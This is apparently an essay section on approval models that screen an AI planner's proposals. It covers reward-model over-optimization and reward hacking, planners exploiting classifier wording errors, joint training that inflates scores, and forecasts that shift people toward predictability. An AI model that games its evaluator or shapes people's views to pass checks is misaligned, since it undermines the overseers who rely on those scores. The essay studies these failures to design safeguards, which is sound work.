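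In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, predicted synthetic patients' choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in cost, expected survival and effects on health, and was correct about 70% of the time. The 50 patients were generated from the answers of real people who had had cancer, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a model would predict a real patient's choices from their emails.

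Earp and colleagues expect better from systems that interview people first. They cite a study in which researchers built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews, then gave both the people and the simulations a standard social survey. The simulations matched the people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so it is not comparable to surrogates' accuracy. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation that did 85% as well would be right 68% of the time.

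No study can check a prediction against what a comatose patient wants at that moment. Researchers instead compare predictions with what healthy people say about imagined illnesses. Patients who recover can be asked, but they may have changed their minds. Surrogates' judgments cannot be checked either, so this is no reason to prefer surrogates to a predictor. But a hospital could use a predictor for years without learning how often it was wrong.

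### Accuracy and autonomy

Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the patient's reasons, which takes a relationship with the person. A correct guess could just be lucky. Earp and colleagues answer that if a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with poor odds of recovery, it helps his family to know this even if nobody knows why. A language model could also point to evidence, such as an old email saying he would never want to live without being able to communicate. The family could then judge how much weight to give the email.

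This answer succeeds if the predictor is only a source of evidence. It is a weaker reply to Marco Annoni, another critic, who holds that autonomy is more than having one's preferences satisfied. Enoch's distinction helps with his objection. An unconscious patient cannot exercise sovereignty, so the main remaining concern is whether the treatment fits her deep commitments, and a good prediction can help with that. But an adult who is awake and able to decide also has a claim to make the decision herself, which no prediction can satisfy.

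The philosophical argument also affects what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues say that it should identify the treatment most consistent with a patient's values, not the one the patient would have chosen. A patient's fear of needles, for example, should not lead doctors to withhold a drug. This is sensible medicine, but the accuracy studies measure agreement with stated choices. Each correction for fear or weakness of will moves the prediction further from what researchers can check. It also gives the model's designers more influence over which of a patient's wishes count.

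Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, worry that an accurate personalized predictor might oblige surrogates, morally or even legally, to follow it, since surrogates are supposed to decide as the patient would have. Surrogates could then no longer choose what they believed was best for the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that using the predictor should be optional and that hospitals should keep people responsible for the decision. But even under such a policy, a relative may go along with the prediction for fear of having to defend a disagreement.

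Surrogates seem to want a predictor's help while keeping their authority over decisions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Patients disagree more about who should decide. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* reports a survey in which about a third of people who had not named a surrogate wanted their doctors to decide. Many of those who preferred their families said their families knew what they wanted, but the accuracy studies give some reason to doubt this.

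Medical models that predict a patient's wishes are easier to defend than a planner that acts on predicted votes, because the patient cannot answer and a person still makes the decision. A city council may be busy, which is a reason to ask it fewer questions, but unlike the patient it can usually answer them.

The medical debate has also produced two ways to combine a prediction with the person's own authorization. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to determine their treatment. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest having the personalized predictor draft a person's advance instructions, which the person could correct while still able to. A council could likewise let an approval model draft its transit policy, provided that councillors read the draft and vote on it.

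### When people's own judgment is unreliable

Wei Dai objects to approval models because he expects AI to change people's circumstances so quickly that their experience will not prepare them for the choices they face. A model of their judgment would reproduce its faults, and a more accurate model would reproduce them more exactly. Suppose a planner asks city councillors to approve replacing every bus with driverless taxis and selling the depots. Because the councillors have never run a city without depots, a correct prediction that they would approve is very weak evidence that they should.

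Dai told Rohin Shah in 2019 that he was disappointed by how little of Drexler's report dealt with such problems. The report gave them three short paragraphs, although Drexler had written to Dai that he considered them critically important. Shah was more hopeful because other services could estimate how disruptive a new technology would be, warn when a plan would close off later options, and point out people's blind spots. A planner could consult these as well as the approval model.

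Dai asked how anyone would build a service that forecasts disruption. There are few past cases to learn from, and new technologies differ from old ones in important ways. A narrow system would probably miss the unfamiliar consequences, which are the ones people most need to know about. A general-purpose reasoner might notice them, but by the time it existed, AI would already have created many risky technologies. Dai also didn't see how people would know whether to trust its answers. Shah said he couldn't really explain how to build such services. He was optimistic because AI was generally performing more complex tasks, and he was offering ideas without yet considering whether they were feasible.

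Dai's argument is stronger, but a more modest warning seems feasible. A service could detect that the taxi plan is unlike anything in the approval model's training data, without predicting what would go wrong, and refer the plan to the council. The councillors' judgment is also in doubt, but they can try the taxis in one neighborhood, hear from residents and change their minds before selling a depot. A frozen model can't do any of this. Dai's argument therefore counts against hasty votes as well as predicted ones, and it favors plans that people can reverse.

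### Whose approval counts

So far the council has represented all residents, but residents disagree, a difficulty Drexler acknowledged. Suppose 60% of residents live in the flat center of the city and 40% in the hills, and the model perfectly predicts how each group would rate three networks from 0 to 1.

| Network | Center (60%) | Hills (40%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent buses, center only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
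| Frequent center, a few hill routes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Equal service everywhere | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The majority prefers the center-only network. The mixed network has the highest average rating, and the equal-service network has the highest rating from its least satisfied group. All six predictions are correct, but they don't determine which network has "the residents' approval". Whoever writes the formula for combining the ratings decides that, and the decision is much the same as the council's choice between ridership and coverage. An engineer who averages the ratings could make that choice without noticing.

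As Drexler points out, people have attitudes to one another's preferences, and this makes the formula harder to write. Some residents may object to a stop outside a homeless shelter because they don't want its clients on their bus. An accurate model will predict their disapproval. Whether that disapproval should count against the stop is a moral and sometimes a legal question, which can't be settled by collecting more data about residents' reactions.

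A model that follows the majority can consistently fail the minority, as in decisions about medical treatment. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that withholds treatment in every such case would be right for most people but wrong for everyone who would want to be kept alive. If most of those people share a religion, most of the errors will affect its members. A personalized model could reduce this problem for medical treatment, where each patient can receive a different answer, but not for a bus network, which all the residents have to share.

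### Assistants who anticipate

People often let others act on a guess about what they want. An assistant who has worked for a mayor for ten years books hotels, declines invitations and moves meetings without asking about each one, and nobody thinks the assistant has taken over the mayor's authority. The mayor hired the assistant, sees the results and can reverse any of them. If an approval model predicts what the mayor would approve better than the assistant does, it would be odd to insist that the mayor decide everything personally.

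Enoch's salt example supports this reply. If his daughter knows he likes salt and passes it before he asks, she does not infringe his sovereignty, but she would if he insisted on having the salt and she still refused. Sovereignty requires having the final say, so someone else can act first without infringing it. A council that votes to let the planner place bus stops by predicted approval has given real authorization, and it keeps its authority over the stops as long as it can overrule the planner.

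This is a convincing defense of delegation, but it depends on the council being able to use its power to overrule. Unlike moving a bus stop, selling a depot is hard to reverse once a developer has built apartments on it. Councillors also can't overrule the rejection of a draft they never saw. An assistant makes perhaps a few dozen choices a day, and a mayor will hear complaints about the bad ones, but a planning service could make thousands, which would be harder to oversee. The same difficulty arises when classifiers approve coding agents' commands. A system that gradually changed what people want could also leave them no longer inclined to overrule it, even if they were still free to.

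The council could therefore delegate the decisions it can undo. It might let the planner move any stop by up to 200 meters, provided the city publishes each change and any councillor can reverse it within a month. Route closures, depot sales and changes to the 60/40 split would still need a vote, even if the model had always predicted the council's votes correctly.

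## How hard the other services search against the approval model

A council that delegates only the decisions it can undo limits the damage from a bad prediction. How often a planner acts on bad predictions depends on how it uses the approval model and how many proposals it tries. Some experiments have tested this with text-game agents that consulted a separate model of right and wrong before acting. In others, a language model wrote thousands of answers and a reward model picked the best.

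### Agents that consult a separate conscience

In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues trained a classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one boy always misbehaves and another always behaves well. The classifier predicts whether the behavior described in a sentence fits the norms that the strip teaches. Its accuracy was up to 90% on the comic and about 84% on two other collections of text.

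Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to guide agents in three small text worlds. In two of their designs, they multiplied the agent's task reward by the classifier's score. In another, called policy shaping, they left the task reward unchanged and used the score to re-rank the actions available at each step.

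In one of the worlds, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favor and talking the robber into surrender, so an ordinary agent learned the violent route. The agents with multiplied rewards almost completely avoided that route, and the re-ranking agent usually avoided it. All of them still stopped the robbery.

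The designs used the same classifier in different ways, and they behaved very differently in a post office, where a clerk earns reward by stamping forms and loses some each time it stops to help someone. The agents with multiplied rewards hardly ever helped, because helping earned nothing from the task and multiplying zero by a good score still gives zero. The re-ranking agent helped much more often, but it earned only about 40% of the best task score the researchers observed.

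The classifier was also sensitive to wording. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set of descriptions in the robbery world, the classifier got some actions backwards, so the agent mixed good and bad behavior. On average, the classifier rated the descriptions of "go south" as worse than those of "shoot robbers". These agents could not choose the wording, but a planner that writes its own descriptions could, and it would easily exploit a classifier like this one.

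Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tried a similar idea in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labeling the morally significant actions by severity. The agent's "artificial conscience" was a language model trained on everyday moral judgments. It scored how immoral each action was, based on a short sentence describing the action.

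The agent also estimates Q(c, a), the future game reward it can expect from taking action a in context c. If f(a) is the immorality score and τ is a threshold, the conscience changes that estimate to

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ when f(a) > τ

and leaves it alone otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which is large enough to ban almost any action above the threshold. The conscience is therefore a filter. They also tried subtracting a penalty proportional to the score, and reducing the reward in training by 0.5 for each immoral action. Finally, they replaced the conscience with the annotators' own labels, to see how a perfect one would do.

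| Design | Immorality per episode | Available score earned |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Conscience as a proportional penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Conscience in the training reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Conscience as a filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels in the training reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels as a filter | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The filter cut immorality by 39% with almost no loss in performance. (The paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, which doesn't match its averages.) Perfect labels cut it by 96%, so most of the bad behavior that got past the filter came from the classifier's mistakes. The filter also did better than the training reward that used the same source of judgments, although the comparison is a little unfair because the two used different penalties (10 and 0.5).

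The small loss in score is less impressive than it looks, because these agents earned under 4% of the available score and had few points to lose. In expert walkthroughs of the same games, 17% of the actions that earned reward were immoral, so a better player would face the conflict between reward and morality far more often. The improvement was also uneven, since two games account for about half of the average fall in immoral behavior, and the agent with the conscience behaved worse in three games.

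### Steering a trained agent

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Their version of the artificial conscience predicted how immoral, harmful or power-seeking each action was, and lowered the values of the bad ones during training.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared this with a method that needs no retraining. They trained agents only to score points, and trained separate classifiers to recognize killing, deception, stealing and other kinds of behavior. When an agent played, it chose action a with probability

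π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

where P_classifier gives higher probabilities to actions that look less like the unwanted behavior. At α = 0 the classifier has no influence, and at α = 1 it makes the whole decision. The results below come from ten games, with violations and power-seeking scaled so that a player who chooses at random gets 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
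|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered while playing, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered while playing, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Steering produced fewer violations than the older method, as Mujtaba and colleagues emphasize, but it also lost many points. The conscience in training removed most of the excess violations and lost 7% of the points, while steering at α = 0.5 lost nearly half. At α = 1 the agent played no better than chance. Steering looks better on the particular behavior it targets, with killing falling from 162 to 50 at α = 1.

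The rarity of some events may explain part of the drop in performance. For killing, the researchers had about 100 examples and almost 20,000 counterexamples. A classifier that was right 89% of the time on both groups, about the average accuracy they report, would catch about 89 killings and raise around 2,200 false alarms. Steering an agent with such a classifier pushes it away from many harmless moves. Avoiding one kind of harm can also lead to another. Less killing tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to murder in the games.

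Steering has an advantage not shown in the table. People can change α or switch classifiers without retraining the agent. This fits the requirement that people be able to change an external goal, but the same control can also make the agent behave worse. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers, they undid much of the good behavior that the agent had learned from the artificial conscience.

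None of these agents had much room to search for the classifier's mistakes, because they chose from short lists of actions and could not reword them. The results are good evidence about how an approval model performs when other services search against it lightly, but little evidence about how it would perform against a planner that writes ten thousand drafts.

### Measuring over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the search widens. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. In the notation used for the bus city, M(x) is the proxy's score and A(x) is the gold model's score.

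"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two ways of optimizing a language model's answers against a proxy reward model. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning trains the language model with that score as the reward.

To put an amount on that pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection or training has moved the model's answers from what it would otherwise have written. Selecting the best of n can make an answer up to n times as likely, but most answers gain less than that. The divergence works out at

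KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, the largest number tested. Each tenfold increase in answers adds only about 2.3.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be much lower when there are few possible answers. If a planner can only put a bus stop on one of four corners, and is equally likely to suggest each, the divergence can never exceed log 4, or about 1.4, even if it makes a million suggestions. This supports Christiano's idea of keeping each action small.

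Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, measured from its starting point, follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. (This α has nothing to do with the steering weight in the game experiments.) The first term is the benefit of selection and the β term is the damage. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

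The formula for best-of-n peaks at

d = α/(2β)

and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak comes at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. The gain would disappear at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Under reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is usually further away, but training can also go much further than selection can. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

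The position of the peak depended on the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so people could safely search harder against them. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model writing the answers made surprisingly little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger planner must do more damage for the same amount of selection.

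That reassurance is limited, however, because Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes and did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Agents in late 2026 are far more capable, so a city should not extrapolate from these curves to a planner that can study how its drafts are scored.

The gold model was also an imperfect substitute for people. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy chose from ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which is correct. From a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which the gold model scored poorly. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that the gap between the gold model and real human intentions is another source of over-optimization that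 their experiment leaves out.

Over-optimization also occurs in some training methods that have no separate reward model and instead adjust a language model directly to fit people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

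### What newer reward models change

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under conditions that best-of-n satisfies, true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer can therefore find the best n by measuring true reward at a few values instead of trying them all.

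They also showed that a small flaw at the top of the scale can matter. In one test, the proxy was perfect for 95% of answers, but among the 5% it scored highest, a higher score meant a lower true reward. With 50 candidates, the chance that at least one comes from this flawed region is 92%, and best-of-n then picks an answer from that region. With about 50 or more candidates, a more cautious selection rule earned roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

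In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the basic experiment with current models to test how much the amount of preference data matters. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the best number of candidates, up to 8,192.

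The best achievable gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is now the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. Under the √(log M) formula, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Their mathematical model gives a simple reason. With M comparisons, people have judged at most 2M answers. If those judgments reveal nothing about any other answer, the most anyone can do is pick the best of the ones that people have judged. The gain can then be no more than

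σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this limit and may start to exploit the proxy's errors. Real reward models do generalize to answers that nobody has judged, so the assumption is too strict, but the formula still fits the experiments well.

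So in the bus city, the permitted amount of search should depend on how many relevant judgments the approval model has learned from. Collecting more judgments helps, but slowly, because a planner can write another thousand drafts in much less time than residents need to judge them.

### Limiting the number of candidates and the score

The simplest remedy is to rank fewer drafts. If a planner writes a disastrous draft once in 10,000 tries, the chance that a batch of 100 contains one is at most

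100 × 1/10,000 = 1%

however badly the approval model misjudges it. This guarantee needs no assumption about the approval model. It does assume that the planner rarely writes disasters in the first place, and that nobody lets it quietly discard a thousand drafts before submitting the hundred.

Khalaf and colleagues choose the limit by comparing proxy scores with true reward on a sample of answers and calculating the point where more search starts to lower true reward. A city could do this by asking residents or officials to judge a sample of drafts. The limit would be valid only for the planner and approval model the city tested.

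They also recommend a version of softmax that uses ranks instead of raw scores, so that each candidate's probability is proportional to

exp(λu)

where u is the candidate's rank on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. Using ranks largely answers Wei Dai's objection to softmax, because the top plan can never lead the next one by much, even if its raw score is enormous. The cost is that a truly outstanding plan gets no extra credit either.

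Developers can also limit the score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) studied a method that uses a reward model to steer a language model as it writes each word. When the steering was strong, the reward model's scores rose while GPT-4's ratings of the answers fell. Putting an upper limit on the reward for each word lowered the scores but improved the answers, and with the tightest limit the problem did not appear even under strong steering. This is an experimental result and carries no guarantee. In the bus city, a limit would give the same score to every draft above a certain level, so the planner would gain nothing by polishing a draft that had already reached it.

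### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses at random from the best few percent of its options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nobody told it that crashes matter.

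To build one, developers first choose a base distribution, a source of options that they trust to be mostly harmless, such as networks in the style of human planners. They sort the options by score, keep the top fraction q, and pick one of those at random. An option that originally had probability p(x) now has either no chance or a chance of p(x)/q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any harm that people care about,

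expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

With q at 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the planner picked at random from all the drafts. If one draft in 10,000 is disastrous, the chance of picking it is at most 1%, whereas a planner that always takes the highest-scoring draft might pick it every time.

Best-of-100 has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer, since it also makes no draft more than 100 times as likely. Unlike a quantilizer, it favors the highest-scoring drafts within the top 1%.

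The guarantee depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would know how much harm it contains. If developers have trained the planner to please the approval model, its ordinary drafts may already exploit the model's mistakes, and a bound of 100 times an already large risk gives no protection. *Embedded Agency* also warns that people will be tempted to make q smaller, because performance improves as q shrinks until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build other quantilizers, so a planner that designs its own successor could drop the safeguard.

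Repeated decisions are another difficulty. Taking a 1% risk of disaster 200 times independently gives about an 87% chance of at least one disaster. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows how to compute the policy efficiently, but it has to assume a form of independence between the harm done by different decisions. A hundred small changes that are harmless separately but ruinous together, such as a gradual drift from coverage to ridership, would be a hard case.

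*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same principle to an agent whose reward readings are wrong in a few states. The agent explores, lists every state with a reading above a threshold, and settles in one of them at random. If one state in 10,000 is corrupt, the recommended threshold is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper proves that in a simple setting, where the agent can stay in any state, the loss is close to zero when corrupt states are rare. In the bus city, this amounts to using the approval model to filter the options and then choosing at random among those that pass.

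### Ensembles, pessimism and asking a person

An ensemble is a group of approval models that developers train separately. Suppose three models give a cautious network scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and give a strange one 0.99, 0.97 and 0.50. The strange network has the higher average, but the cautious one ranks higher under a pessimistic rule that uses each network's lowest score, by 0.76 to 0.50.

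If the lowest score is never higher than real approval, the network with the best pessimistic score is at least as good as that score, so the planner cannot succeed with a draft that all the models overrate. But the condition must hold for every draft the planner tries, and models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization. In the title of one of these studies, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Pessimism also penalizes unfamiliar ideas, including good ones.

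The planner can also use disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to consult a person. It could do the same with sensitivity to wording, which it could check by submitting several descriptions of an action from an independent source. If the comic-strip classifier's output changes when the action is rephrased, its prediction for that action isn't very reliable.

Asking a person works well only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose the model badly overrates 100 of 10,000 drafts but is uncertain about 95 of them, which go to the council. If the planner chooses at random from the rest, the chance of picking one of the five remaining errors is about 1 in 2,000. If it picks the draft with the highest score, it may well pick one of those five. Hard search defeats this safeguard the same way it defeats the score, by finding errors the model is confident about. The council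 can partly compensate by also reviewing some drafts the model is certain about.

Fresh human judgments help in another way, by letting developers retrain the approval model before the planner has moved too far. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add

β × d × log k

to the final gold score. They assume that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and they did not test the prediction. It doesn't hold for ever-larger k, and every round requires more of people's time.

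### Which uses the evidence supports

The filter has the best direct evidence. In the Jiminy Cricket games, it reduced bad behavior more than the other designs that used the same moral judgments, and a more accurate classifier would have reduced it much further. The theory of quantilizers suggests how to preserve that benefit with a larger set of drafts. The planner should still not see the approval scores, and the council or a random draw should choose among the drafts that pass the filter. If the planner instead picks the one with the highest approval score, it is ranking the drafts again.

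Ranking drafts by predicted approval is reasonable for short lists. If a city has a good approval model and twenty drafts, searching through more drafts would probably still lead to one people approve of more, but the city can confirm this only by asking people to judge some of the top-ranked drafts. Ranking ten million drafts without that check is hard to justify.

When the approval model fills gaps in a request, it makes only one set of suggestions, so there is almost no search. Over-optimization is therefore unlikely, because it requires choosing among many candidates. The model can still make ordinary mistakes, and none of these experiments tested this use. Using the model to decide when to ask a person has similar advantages, provided that developers never reward the planner for avoiding questions.

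The case for using the model as a training reward is the weakest. Reinforcement learning can move a planner much further from its original behavior than ranking can, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty only acted like stopping training early. With MONA, the planner can still learn single-step tricks. A developer who trains a planner this way needs regular human judgments to know when to stop, and should check the plans afterwards with a different approval model.

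## Whether the approval model stays separate from the people and systems it serves

A city that uses an approval model to check its planner's drafts needs the model to be independent of both the planner and the residents. If developers adjust the model to help the planner succeed, part of each high score comes from that adjustment. If residents approve of a bus lane because they read a published forecast that it would be popular, the forecast is accurate but is poor evidence that the city should build the lane.

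### Do tasks divide into separate services?

Drexler and Rohin Shah argued about the boundaries between services in emails, parts of which Shah posted under his summary of Drexler's report. Drexler thinks a single integrated agent seems more flexible or efficient to many people than a set of services only because its machinery is hidden in an opaque box. An agent that can design a bridge and translate ancient Greek still needs a mechanism for each task and some way to connect them, and engineers could use the same mechanisms in separate services.

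Drexler also expects few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, because these tasks have little in common. He doubts that developers could train one system on everything "end to end", adjusting all its parts at once according to the final result, because unrelated tasks have different final results. He expects focused services to be easier to train and more reliable, since developers can test a skill once and reuse it in many places.

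Shah's forecast that integrated systems will win applied to single tasks, and he agreed that a modular system would cope better with unfamiliar situations. He suggested that people divide large jobs into parts because their brains and experience are limited. He suspected that the sparse links between subjects also reflect human limits, but said he didn't know how to argue for this. Another commenter proposed a test that would connect the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and check whether training strengthens the connections.

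Drexler's examples favor his side because Greek and celestial mechanics have little in common. Planning a bus network and predicting what residents will think of it are related tasks. A planner that anticipates objections writes better first drafts, so developers have a practical reason to connect it closely to the approval model. Drexler himself lists jointly fine-tuning services that often work together as one way to integrate them.

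Shah warned that as services become more integrated, people will find it harder to work out what information each one has and to notice when one misbehaves. He did not assume that an integrated system would have long-term goals. If developers specialized it for a bounded task, it might never search for long-term plans. But a merged planner and approval model could fail the city even without such goals, because the council would no longer have a separate approval score to check.

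### Training the services together

A commenter on Shah's summary asked why services couldn't send training signals to one another. For example, a language service might supply a translator, several text classifiers and the autocorrect on people's keyboards. Each could send its errors back to the language service, which would then improve for all of them. Developers can represent such a network as a stochastic computation graph, a diagram of linked calculations, some involving chance, and use it to estimate how each part affected the final result. The commenter conjectured that such a network, trained end to end, is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent.

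Shah broadly agreed that systems range from fully modular to fully joint. He thought the main drawback of joint training would be opacity, because the services would come to share representations that people could not read.

The commenter did not prove the conjecture, which is easy to overinterpret. Selecting a system's parts for an objective does not make that objective the system's own goal. Drexler's point that almost any consistent behavior maximizes something also applies here.

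Joint training could still spoil an approval model in a simple way. Suppose developers train the model to be accurate and also to help the planner get its drafts passed. For each draft, they adjust the score M to minimize

(M − A)² − λM

where A is the draft's real approval and λ is the weight they put on high scores. The minimum is at

M = A + λ/2

so if λ is 0.2, every score is 0.1 too high. A draft with a real approval of 0.55 scores 0.65 and clears a threshold of 0.6. Nobody would choose this formula for an approval model, but developers who tune both services to get more plans adopted are doing something similar.

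Freezing the approval model while the planner trains prevents this inflation. The planner can still learn to exploit the model's mistakes, but the model continues to predict approval, and developers can test its predictions against people's real reactions.

### How developers build systems now

Drexler believes that events have supported his forecast. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that systems with many components "have become dominant" and that coordinating them has become central. But he is judging his own forecast, and the evidence he cites is a 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that leading results increasingly come from such systems.

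*AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes how developers also move in the other direction, building a useful system from several parts and later absorbing it into one model. For example, users once had to prompt language models to reason step by step, and this practice led to OpenAI's o1, which was trained to do so. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used one network both to propose moves in Go and to judge positions.

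AlphaGo Zero is an awkward example for Drexler because it combined a proposer with an evaluator, which is what the city wants to avoid. But the rules of Go decide who wins regardless of what the network predicts, so a network that overrates its own moves loses games. Only the residents can show whether a bus planner has overrated its own plan, and they judge the plan after the city has changed the routes.

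The models behind the services have also become more general. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialized systems, whereas language models let a single general technology provide many services. He added that developers still specialize these models through further training and prompts.

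The limited evidence on AI design in 2025 and 2026 therefore favors Drexler's view on the separation of roles and Shah's view on which models fill them. A developer can still make planning and checking separate steps, but if the same general model does both, the check is not very independent.

In a later comment, Shah described a pattern that fits both trends. At any given time, structured systems handle the hardest tasks. As data and computing power grow, single models take over those tasks, and people build new structured systems for even harder ones. He expected this to continue until AI reached roughly human level or a little beyond. If he is right, people will keep approval models separate only where they accept some loss of performance. A city could keep the two separate by buying the planner and the approval model from different developers and forbidding them to train either model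 on the other's outputs.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Buying the approval model from another developer would not separate it from the residents. Shah worried that a powerful agent might manipulate people to make them easier to predict, but he exempted ordinary approval services because they don't search for ways to influence anyone. However, a prediction can influence people even if no part of the system searches for ways to influence them.

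*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict, such as a stock forecast that can bankrupt a company. When data changes, developers usually retrain the model on recent outcomes and release it again, but the model has already influenced those outcomes.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to the bus city. Suppose 60% of residents would approve of a new bus lane if they saw no forecast. If the city publishes a forecast, some residents follow the crowd, and approval rises by a fifth of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The percentage who approve is then

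60 + 0.2 × (forecast − 50)

A forecast of 60% produces 62% approval. Developers retrain the model, it forecasts 62%, and approval rises to 62.4%. With further retraining, the forecast and the result converge at 62.5%.

Developers could instead choose whichever forecast has the lowest error after its own influence on residents. They would get a different answer.

| How developers choose the forecast | Forecast | Actual approval |
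|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees it | 60% | 60% |
| They retrain until it stops changing | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| They minimize error, counting its influence | 66.7% | 63.3% |

The 66.7% forecast is more than three points too high, but its average squared error in predicting individual residents is slightly lower than that of the 62.5% forecast (0.2333 against 0.2344). This is because it pushes opinion further from an even split, and residents are easier to predict when more of them agree. Shah worried about this incentive to make people more predictable, which comes from how developers score the model. Ordinary retraining does not create this incentive, because it only fits each new model to the latest reactions.

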